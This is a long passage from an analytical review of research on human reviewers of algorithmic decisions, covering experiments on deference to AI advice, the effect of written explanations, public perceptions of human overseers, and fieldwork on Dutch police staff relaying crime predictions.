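A reviewer improves decisions only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claim is fraudulent, and suppose the system is right with probability a. If the reviewer rejects a share c of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, her accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the system is right 60 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 9 times as likely, and at 99 per cent more than 99 times.

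Doctors in a recent experiment missed that target even while their system was working well. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had reached 96 per cent accuracy in validation. It was actually right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

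In the first ten cases the physicians got 81 per cent right, and would have done better by accepting every answer the system gave. They must have rejected at least 9 per cent of its right answers. In the last ten cases the system was always wrong, and the physicians got 58 per cent right. There were only two possible answers, so they rejected 58 per cent of the system's wrong answers and accepted 42 per cent. From the second ten cases onwards, they did better than the system but worse than physicians judging without it.

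Few of the physicians noticed that the system had become less reliable. Only six reported this without being asked about it specifically, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. The physicians' average trust rating for the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and their confidence in their own answers fell by almost as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Yet physicians who judged the recordings without help were no less accurate at the end than at the start.

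The last ten cases are hard to interpret, because Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound with an image from a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra sign that something was wrong, but it may itself have confused people.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

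Experienced doctors can also fail to use a system's correct answers. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of cases of a severely narrowed heart valve. An AI system identified all of these cases from the measurements in the scan. The cardiologists had authority over the diagnosis, and their diagnoses hardly changed when they could see the system's answers. Those of the most experienced changed least. AI assistance did make reporting faster and more consistent between cardiologists.

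A reviewer can also gain a lot from a system while picking up a few new errors from it. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested doctors who classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. In 33 of their 800 readings, though, they were right without the model but wrong with it, typically where the report was ambiguous. A hospital would probably accept that trade-off, but it would have trouble finding the 33 new errors in its records, because no override appears when a doctor adopts the system's mistake.

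### Judging the case before seeing the answer

In the heart-sound experiment, having physicians answer before they saw the system's output clearly didn't reduce deference in the way the researchers had predicted. Half of the physicians answered first and could then revise their answer. When the system was always wrong, their final answers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the physicians who saw the system's answer first. The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had only 24 people. The first answers were no less accurate than in earlier rounds, so these physicians must have given up correct answers after seeing wrong ones.

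Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found something similar among 150 laypeople from Spain who judged defendants. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Both groups gave their own judgements as high, medium or low.

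| Participants who were correct | AI rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, own judgement with the rating off the screen | 37% | 66% |
| AI wrong, decision with the rating on the screen | 34% | 43% |
| AI right, own judgement correct in both cases | 63% | 35% |

In the group that judged first, 49 of 74 people were correct before they saw the wrong rating and 32 were correct afterwards, which is not significantly better than the group that saw the rating first. Only ten of the 74 adopted the system's answer. Another 32 chose "medium", which was also wrong but avoided contradicting the witnesses or the system. The last row of the table shows how much accuracy people lose by judging alone when the system is right.

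In a second experiment with 260 participants and nine cases, Agudo and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 and witness statements that were easier to interpret. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI wrongly suggested guilt, participants who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. The wrong rating influenced the participants who saw it, but most of them presumably still thought the defendant innocent.

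Agudo and colleagues review earlier results that were more encouraging. Green and Chen asked people to estimate whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who decided before seeing the AI's answer did better when it was wrong, although it still influenced them somewhat.

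An independent judgement may be valuable only if the reviewer can't quietly drop it. A benefits office could record the caseworker's first view and, before she can revise it, send any disagreement with the model to a colleague. This would add time to every claim and would not help where her first view was worse than the model's.

### Reviewers who see only what the model sees

In the criminal cases, participants had enough evidence to detect the system's error. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave reviewers less evidence. Their 292 participants, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each profile listed nine facts, such as the student's favourite subject and family background. Participants chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from another person, knowing that both were off by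 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers made 108 participants accept the estimate they chose unchanged and let the other 184 change it.

Those who had to accept the estimate chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting people change the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but the predictions were slightly worse. People changed 63 per cent of the estimates, and the average error was 18.0 percentiles with changes and 17.4 without. They were slightly less likely to change estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles (60 per cent) than more accurate ones (64 per cent), and when they did change the bad ones, they changed them by less.

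Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake", but the participants may have had no way of knowing when to intervene. The model had used the same nine facts they were shown, so when its estimate was far off, the student was probably unlike most others with that profile, and nothing on the screen showed this. A teacher who knew that the student had been ill on the day of the test could easily have corrected the estimate.

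Local knowledge of this kind is the best reason to have a caseworker. Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 claims and is wrong about 100 of them. A fact that only the caseworker can see, such as a landlord's letter about the second name on a lease, appears in 50 of the false flags and 18 of the 900 correct ones. If she rejects those 68 flags, she corrects 50 errors and adds 18, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 68. If she rejected 68 flags at random, she would correct about 7 errors and add about 61, so the number would rise to about 154. By relying on that fact, she is 25 times as likely to reject a false flag as a correct one. She needs a ratio above 9 to reduce errors, because there are 9 correct flags for each false one.

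Neither Sele and Chugunova nor Gaudeul and colleagues could observe this benefit, because both gave the reviewers and the model the same information. The professionals in the hiring and lending study thought their value lay in what the experiment left out, such as an applicant's circumstances and the impression someone makes in an interview. They may well be right, but the experiment didn't test this.

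*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) offers some indirect evidence from warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software recommends a box size for each order. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders on which they expected the packer would probably overrule it. Packers then departed from the software's advice 19.3 per cent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Packers may overrule the software because they notice things about the goods that aren't in the software's data, or they may just prefer a box that is easier to fill. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

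Reviewers often have less information than the model, and Sele and Chugunova expect human corrections to do more harm in that case. The caseworker also has less information than the model, even if she has seen the landlord's letter.

### Written reasons and deference

In several recent experiments, written explanations made reviewers more likely to follow the system but no more accurate, even though explanations are supposed to narrow the reviewers' information gap.

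Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real proposals on global health should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with such recommendations plus a written rationale. With either form of AI help, they were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On subjective criteria, they were 12 points more likely to follow a recommendation if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts and community screeners responded in much the same way.

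Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, later analysed the quality of the 3,002 screening decisions. They report that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding a rationale to a simple "pass" or "fail" brought no further improvement. However, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the research in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance.

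According to the newer version, people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal. Eye-tracking results in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) fit that account. Participants liked and looked at the explanations that came with the system's advice on a shift plan, but gave less of their attention to the plan itself. They accepted about as much of the advice as they did without explanations.

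Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's factual reasons for rejection overruled it more often, especially when it had supplied a rationale. This might mean that careful reading protects people from bad advice, or equally that people who already disagreed went looking for support for their view.

A language model's rationale is also weak evidence and no substitute for a payroll record. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generates the rationale by the same process as the recommendation, and that the rationale offers no real insight into how the model reached its answer.

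*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. The study asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. Exploratory results suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made people slower and less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

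People followed a mostly correct model more often without becoming measurably more accurate, perhaps because the gain was too small to detect. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 5 percentage points, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points, which is easy to miss in an experiment of this size. If the model were right only half the time, accuracy wouldn't rise at all. An explanation can improve accuracy by more than this only if it helps people reject the wrong answers, and these explanations didn't.

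### Advice that fits a stereotype

Deference may also depend on who the affected person is. Agudo and colleagues summarise an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants saw an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Participants followed the estimate more readily when it confirmed their prejudices by rating a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

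The results from the hiring and lending study are less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they liked, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. But preferences had about the same influence whether people used the fair model, the generic model or no model, so the AI neither suppressed nor amplified the professionals' biases. Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, seem to have treated the same algorithm differently depending on the defendant's race.

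The MIT Solve screeners were also especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection. In a benefits office, reviewers with this tendency would question decisions to stop payments less often than decisions to pay. The office's overall override rate would not show either pattern. If reviewers rejected 60 of 100 false flags against one group of claimants and 20 of 100 against another, the office would see only that they caught 40 per cent of false flags, unless it counted each group separately.

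### Pay, practice and feedback

Paying participants more for better choices didn't solve the problem in two of these experiments. Sele and Chugunova paid up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, and people who could change the estimates still made them slightly worse. The pay in the hiring and lending study rewarded people for following a discriminatory model. Neither experiment varied the pay terms, so we don't know what would have happened with different pay. The bonus experiment by Holstein and colleagues did vary them, and suggests that pay can help if it directs attention to the cases where the AI is unsure, though it can't give reviewers facts they don't have.

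Practice with a system can lead people to trust it too much. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the product's credibility, and the radiologists in their study then followed many of the wrong ones. Feedback doesn't necessarily teach people to spot errors either. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right, and explanations still made them more likely to follow wrong predictions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

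These experiments don't directly test whether training reviewers on a system's known errors helps them catch new ones. A researcher could test this by showing one group of reviewers the system's past mistakes and another group ordinary cases, then giving both groups the same new mistakes. The professionals in the hiring and lending study asked for something close to this training. They wanted to know how their decisions had turned out and when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems worth trying, although the study behind the recommendation didn't test it.

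Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to notice a failing system. For example, suppose a classifier's accuracy drops from 96 to 90 per cent. A physician who reads 20 recordings would expect about one error before the drop and two after it, even if she recognised every error. A hospital that compared 1,000 of the system's answers with confirmed diagnoses would expect 40 errors before and 100 after, a difference that is hard to overlook. If the hospital monitors the system this way, the physician can concentrate on her patient.

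### Averages across hundreds of experiments

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23.

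For an office that now decides every claim by hand, the relevant comparison is with people alone. An office thinking of adding reviewers to an automated system has reason to worry about the loss, particularly if the system is already better than its staff. The benchmark is demanding, because it is the better performer in each experiment, chosen after the fact. Still, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes the same shortfall in earlier experiments on matching photographs of faces, where people with AI help never did better than the AI alone.

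Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance most when the AI was better than they were. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which summarises the 2024 meta-analysis, reports that collaboration was more beneficial when people were better than the AI, and that adding a person often reduced performance when the AI was better. Both can be true because a weak reviewer can gain a lot from a strong system and still overrule many of its right answers.

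Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This may be consistent with the results on written reasons. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes her follow it more often will tend to raise her score, even if she gets no better at finding its mistakes. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

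Combinations of a person and an AI did better on both comparisons when the two divided the work. That is only a correlation, but it fits what the individual experiments suggest about information. A caseworker probably adds more by phoning the claimant to ask about the lease, which the model can't do, than by rereading data the model has already scored.

### Short tasks and long careers

Most participants in the experiment on persuasive explanations finished within 20 minutes. Researchers have to make the system fail often to learn anything from such a short session. If it were wrong once in 100 cases, someone who read 40 cases would have only a one-in-three chance of seeing an error. In the mammogram study, 30 per cent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the criminal cases a third of the ratings were wrong.

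Reviewers who meet that many errors may become suspicious sooner than they would at work, so the experiments may understate deference. A caseworker who has handled correct flags for three years has also had far more time than a participant to stop checking them. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on an accurate system may also erode a doctor's own skill. But an experienced caseworker may have learned which kinds of claim the model gets wrong, which no participant can learn in an afternoon. The mammogram and heart-valve results suggest that experience can make people either more resistant to bad advice or less open to good advice, so its net effect in a benefits office is hard to predict.

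Errors that researchers invent may also differ from those a system makes on its own. The false ratings in the criminal cases contradicted every witness. Sele and Chugunova's model made its own errors, and people were no better at finding them than if they had chosen estimates at random. A real fraud model probably makes both obvious and subtle errors, and a reviewer's success will depend on the proportion of each.

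The experiments also leave out most of the conditions of the job. The physicians in the heart-sound study couldn't examine the patient, look at other clinical signs or order another test. No participant faced a queue, a manager with a savings target or a claimant on the phone. Some of these conditions would make errors easier to find and others harder, and laboratory results don't show which effect would be larger. Agudo and colleagues used laypeople in place of officials, citing earlier evidence that the two groups behave alike in such tasks. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants.

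Even in medicine, where the research is extensive, relatively few of the studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* measured what happened to patients, and many took place in controlled settings. Of the 140 reports reviewed, 121 favoured people working with AI over people alone, usually because those with AI were more accurate, worked faster or liked the system.

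## Experiments and surveys on how affected people receive a relayed decision

A caseworker can make a difference to a claimant without changing the outcome of his case. When she phones to say that his payment has stopped, he may feel listened to, learn why it stopped, and believe that a person checked the computer's work. One call can have all three effects, but none guarantees the others. A liaison with no access to the file can still listen, a letter can give a reason, and a claimant can believe that someone checked the decision when nobody did.

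### Landlords and the city inspector

Amsterdam designed a system to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals for its enforcement staff, but the pandemic delayed it and the city has not deployed it. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues described the system to 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists and asked what they thought of it.

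Participants talked about whether officials would listen, give reasons and check for errors. One landlord wanted officials to "give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue", even though some owners might lie. The same landlord thought that databases could be out of date and that somebody had to check, and eight of the 21 participants expected civil servants to correct the system's errors. Twenty judged the decision-maker's integrity by the basis for the decision, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken. Some objected to any decision based on what other people had done. Only three said that officials should be polite and show empathy, although five others mentioned qualities such as care and commitment.

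The researchers then ran an online experiment with 223 people. In one version of the story, the AI evaluated a reported property, and the owner got a warning letter if the AI found an illegal rental. In the other, a civil servant looked at the AI's output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the warning. The AI either calculated a probability or checked a list of conditions, and used either public records or camera footage.

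People rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker higher for ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and integrity (sticking to acceptable principles). When the researchers analysed these three ratings together, each extra point for ability went with 0.42 more points for fairness, and each extra point for integrity with 0.63. Benevolence was not significantly associated with fairness. The average benevolence rating was negative even with a civil servant, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone.

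People therefore seem to have found the process fairer because they thought someone competent and principled was deciding, not because they expected kindness. This explanation is tentative because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and anyone with a good general impression of the city would probably have scored everything higher.

The experiment provides less evidence about reasons. Rules did no better than probabilities on perceived integrity overall, despite what the landlords had said, but every participant saw which factors the system considered, so nobody judged a decision that came without any explanation. In earlier experiments that Yurrita and colleagues review, explanations made people feel better informed, and those who felt better informed tended to see the decision as fairer.

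Two earlier experiments found no significant difference between people's views of an AI system alone and one with a human involved. In both, the human only supervised the AI, and in one, only when the AI's confidence was low. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their own result may differ because their civil servant made the final decision, though they also measured people's views differently. If they are right, people can distinguish a human who makes the decision from one who only supervises when the role is described to them, but a claimant on the phone usually has to guess which role the human has.

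### The value of an unnamed professional

Even a vague description of the human's job was enough to reassure people in a survey about government decisions. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, had 294 Americans each rate 30 short descriptions of decisions by a computer program, such as which potholes a city fixes or which prisoners get parole. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Each description gave an error rate of between 10 and 50 per cent and stated that the organisation told citizens about the program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither.

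The average rating was 9 with the professional, −4 with notice alone and −26 with neither. Another 305 people rated similar decisions that officials made without a program, giving them an average of −9. So people preferred a program with an overseer to officials deciding alone. This suggests that they valued a second look more than a human decision as such, although the descriptions of human decisions did not mention oversight. In an experiment with 164 people, Sanchez Velez (2025, *LEGIT OR NOT?*) also found that automated decisions in the Dutch public sector seemed less legitimate without human oversight.

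Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong decisions lowered a program's rating by 10.8 points, while replacing mere notice with a professional overseer raised it by 11.1. To participants, the overseer therefore made up for about 10 more wrong decisions in every 100. Compared with having neither notice nor an overseer, having an overseer made up for about 32, so an overseen program that was wrong 40 per cent of the time would score about as well as one with neither safeguard that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Part of that larger figure probably reflects annoyance at secrecy, because participants read that the organisation did not notify citizens.

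The overseer mattered most where people had the most to lose. Compared with notice, the gain was 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services, but only a statistically insignificant 2 for potholes. A benefits office resembles the health services case more than the potholes one, so it can expect a good deal of undeserved credit if its review is a formality.

The same researchers, Martin and Waldman, got a different result for companies in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). Their nine surveys, with more than 4,000 participants in total, covered programs that choose advertisements and songs, remove videos, select job applicants and settle insurance claims. In the four surveys that mentioned safeguards, having a professional overseer never scored significantly higher than giving notice, and in one survey it scored 6 points lower.

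It isn't clear why. The company descriptions gave no error rates, so participants had less reason to want someone to catch errors. The descriptions also included songs and advertisements, for which an overseer may seem as unnecessary as one for potholes. Either explanation would mean that people want a checker when they are thinking about mistakes. Companies may also get less credit than governments for hiring one.

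### Unwelcome reasons and the right to appeal

Learning the reason for a decision can make it seem less legitimate. In one of the company surveys, Martin and Waldman also told respondents that the decision was partly based on the person's online activity, their race or the day of the week. The average legitimacy rating was −14, compared with 26 in a survey that left this information out. Race lowered ratings by 47 points compared with online activity, and the day of the week lowered them by 35.

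A truthful liaison may therefore make her employer look worse, as she should if the reason for the decision is a bad one. But an employer that doesn't want claimants to complain has an incentive to keep her uninformed, and she has an incentive to make up an acceptable reason. Claimants will accept "probably your change of address" more readily than "you resemble people who cheated", which is the kind of reasoning that some of the landlords rejected. If a survey asked only whether claimants were satisfied with their explanation, she would score higher by guessing.

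An appeal was the only safeguard that clearly helped in the company surveys, and it helped people who had lost. Without any safeguard, decisions averaged 33 when the outcome was good and −4 when it was bad. When the individual could appeal to a review board, the averages were 36 and 18, which cut the gap between good and bad outcomes by about half. Some of this improvement probably came from mentioning any safeguard, since the gap was smaller throughout the survey that included safeguards. An appeal made almost no difference when the decision was based on race, which suggests that a good procedure doesn't make every reason for a decision acceptable.

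These ratings measure how legitimate people think a decision is when someone can appeal it, not whether they would appeal it themselves. A claimant who needs the money may appeal a decision he considers legitimate, and one who finds the forms too daunting may accept a decision he considers outrageous.

### A program's words from a human mouth

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, tested an extreme form of the liaison's role. They hired people, whom they called "echoborgs", to sit opposite participants and repeat the chatbot replies they heard through a hidden earpiece. For comparison, other participants read the chatbot's replies on a screen. The conversations lasted ten minutes and could be about anything inoffensive.

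| What participants knew beforehand | What the researchers counted | Text on a screen | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Correctly picked out the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner was either using a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot | Thought the partner was imitating one | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Nothing about chatbots | Said they felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

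In the first experiment, participants knew that both speakers were only repeating words from other people or a program. The human voice hardly affected their ability to spot the chatbot, but it raised their rating of how human the chatbot seemed from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10. In the other two experiments, participants had to work out for themselves where the words came from, and most assumed the person in front of them had chosen the words.

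Fifteen of the 20 participants who met a human speaker in the third experiment suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. Some thought the study was about shy people or people with a disability such as autism. They attributed the chatbot's odd answers to the speaker. The 20 were also less comfortable than the participants who read a screen, averaging 3.4 out of 10 compared with 5.5, and did not find their partner any more human.

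A claimant could easily make the same mistake with a liaison who reads from a screen. If he asks why his payment stopped and the answer doesn't fit his question, he may conclude that the liaison is evasive or badly trained and complain about her, without considering the system that produced the answer. Telling him that she is reading out a computer's explanation would probably help, since participants who knew where the words came from were rarely fooled.

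Participants in these experiments made small talk, and none of them received a decision. The groups were small, and the third experiment used a single speaker, whose replies took several seconds to arrive. The chatbots of 2015 also failed to follow a conversation far more often than current language models do. A liaison who repeated a modern system's words would probably sound more natural, which would make the conversation less uncomfortable but also remove the clues that led 15 people to suspect a script.

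A later experiment, *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, found that participants tried harder to repair misunderstandings when a chatbot's replies appeared to come from a human. This could help a claimant whose caseworker misunderstands why there is a second name on his lease, because he is more likely to explain again that it is his brother's. But if the caseworker can neither record the explanation nor pass it on, the extra effort does not help him, and he may not make it again when he reaches someone who can help.

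### Reassurance that nobody has earned

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the main worry, arguing that human involvement can spread the use of AI without making anything better. It gives the example of two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI system to plan treatments. One follows the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them. Patients may trust the second hospital more even if its doctors can't tell good plans from bad ones, can't explain them or aren't allowed to change them. Sele and Chugunova's experiment is consistent with this argument, since people chose a model's estimate more often when they could change it, and their changes made the predictions slightly worse.

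The government survey supports this worry. Participants gave credit for a professional they knew almost nothing about, even though the description included the error rate. They didn't know whether the professional could overturn a decision. They may have assumed that the professional would catch some of the errors, which is reasonable if the person's job is oversight but wrong if the person is only a nominal approver.

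Whether an overseer deserves the reassurance she gives people then depends on the office she works in. Based on the survey's trade-off between legitimacy and accuracy, she would have to prevent about 10 wrong decisions in every 100 to justify the extra legitimacy she brings compared with notice. Human review in Michigan would easily meet that standard if it caused the whole difference between 93 and 44 per cent wrong fraud findings. A reviewer of a system that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time can't meet it even if she catches every error. The standard is only rough, because people may also value an overseer for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to hold responsible.

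Yurrita and colleagues' result is less troubling because their participants read that a civil servant would evaluate the output and make the decision, and it was reasonable to think better of such a process. But an office could use the same description for a caseworker who approves outputs with little review. A useful follow-up study would tell some participants that the civil servant has 12 seconds per case, or has changed one decision in the past year. If the ratings stayed high, people would be responding to the mere presence of a human. If they fell, offices could earn trust by publishing such details, and offices with superficial reviews would have a reason to withhold them.

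### A hearing when the outcome stands

Some defenders of human intermediaries would reply that courtesy and a hearing are worth having even if the decision stays the same. Both legitimacy papers draw on work by Tom Tyler, who found that people who lose are more willing to accept a decision if the process was fair and they had a chance to speak. Other researchers, whom Waldman and Martin also cite, have found that people think less of a court when they disagree with its rulings, so a fair process does not fully make up for an unwelcome outcome.

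The halved gap between good and bad outcomes seems to support Tyler, but an appeal is a chance to change the result. Martin and Waldman never told participants that the appeal had failed or was bound to fail. Six of the landlords thought treating owners with consideration meant letting them discuss and argue, but the officials in their case still had a decision to make. In-Mind mentions research in which people preferred dealing with a human partly because they thought they might persuade one. None of this shows that people value a hearing that cannot affect anything. Someone who later learns that his hearing could not have made a difference may well feel worse than if he had received a letter.

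These data offer even weaker support for courtesy alone. Benevolence did not predict fairness once ability and integrity were taken into account, and the echoborg's human presence made people less comfortable. But courtesy is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve ratings, because a man who has just lost his rent money deserves a considerate phone call.

He also deserves to know what the caller can do for him. A liaison can listen, tell him plainly that she can't change the decision, and give him the name of someone who can. This keeps most of what is good about the call and removes the false impression. The call may be less soothing, which an employer might see as a drawback, but soothing a claimant with a good case doesn't help him if it leads him not to appeal.

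### Imagined decisions and real losses

The people in these surveys had lost nothing from the decisions they judged. Waldman and Martin's participants rated 30 descriptions in about ten minutes and earned $1.70. Yurrita and colleagues told their story in the third person so that people's views wouldn't depend on whether they had won or lost. That is sensible for comparing procedures, but it leaves out the personal outcome, which matters most to a claimant whose payment has stopped. The worst possible outcome in the story was a warning letter. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that their results would have differed if all the participants had rented out property themselves.

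Claimants also know things about their own cases that participants can't learn from a vignette. A participant may read that 10 per cent of decisions are wrong, but a mother who lost Child Benefit over a flight she never took knows that hers is. Assurances that a professional oversees the process may make her angrier, because they imply that someone looked at her case and still got it wrong. Or she may be relieved that she can explain her case to a person. The surveys can't show which reaction is more common, or how either changes after three weeks without money.

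Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't establish whether the office has any right to stop payments in this way. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises research on fair machine learning for proposing statistical tests of fairness without asking whether anyone should have the power in the first place. Ratings of legitimacy don't establish this either, because people can approve of a power that nobody should have.

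A benefits office could learn more by running an experiment when it phones people whose payments have stopped. It could randomly vary whether the caller gives the specific reason, asks if anything is missing from the file, or explains who checked the decision and how. It could then record who appeals and who wins, and have a separate team re-examine a sample of all the cases, including those nobody appealed.

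The sample matters because a reassuring call can do harm that would look like success in a satisfaction survey. Suppose the office wrongly stops 100 people's payments. If they are told by automated letter, 40 appeal and get their money back, but only 25 do if a caseworker makes a friendly call and says that she has checked everything. Claimants who got the call would report more trust in the office, even though 15 more of them would have lost money they were entitled to.

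## Field studies of staff who translate and explain a system's output

Researchers have spent months alongside staff who have to explain a system's output even when they don't understand it, as a caseworker might when a claimant asks why his payment has stopped. Fieldwork can show what staff say in these situations. Survey experiments can't, because the researchers write the official's part themselves. The field researchers found that staff who don't understand a system seldom admit it to the people they advise. Some make up reasons for its output, and in the Dutch police some ended up replacing the output itself.

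*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives the most detailed account. Waardenburg followed a department of about 15 intelligence officers at a police station in a large Dutch city, who relayed an algorithm's crime predictions to police managers. Between October 2016 and April 2019, she observed their work for 565 hours and held 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. The department trusted her enough to let her do some of the work, and she eventually showed new colleagues how to use the system. Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva later published the study as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

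### The map and its missing reasons

The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, to help managers decide where and when to send patrols. It divides the country into 125-metre squares and predicts where crimes such as burglary and car theft are most likely in each four-hour block of the coming week. Of the model's 47 variables, 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 describe the population, such as the average house price.

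The intelligence officers saw a map on which darker squares had a higher predicted risk. The data scientists later showed them the list of variables, but not which ones had mattered for a particular square. One officer, Fred, said he needed to know this to decide what to recommend. He could suggest that patrols drive around a square that was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, the police would do better to warn them to improve their locks.

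The data scientists replied that the algorithm couldn't easily show this, and that its mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg describes the resulting boundary as impassable, which seems too strong for this model. CAS uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that in its ordinary form calculates

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a crime in the square, each x is a variable's value, and each b is the weight the model learned for it. Someone with the weights could compare a red square with an average one and add up how much of the difference came from the crime variables and how much from the population variables, which is roughly what Fred had asked for. The answer would be imprecise, because the variables overlap, and it wouldn't explain why burglars choose a street, but it would have given him more information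 than a coloured square did.

The officers' information gap resulted partly from how the police had organised the work. The data scientists sat in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. They assumed the officers could use police databases to explain the predictions without knowing how the model worked.

### Messengers

Before CAS, the intelligence officers had a low-status back-office job looking up crime numbers and suspects for their colleagues. Evaluators from the Dutch police academy then suggested that the officers also update the predictions, add information to them and explain them, which was close to a liaison's job. The officers could correct a prediction, for example after the police had caught a burglar, but managers decided where patrols went.

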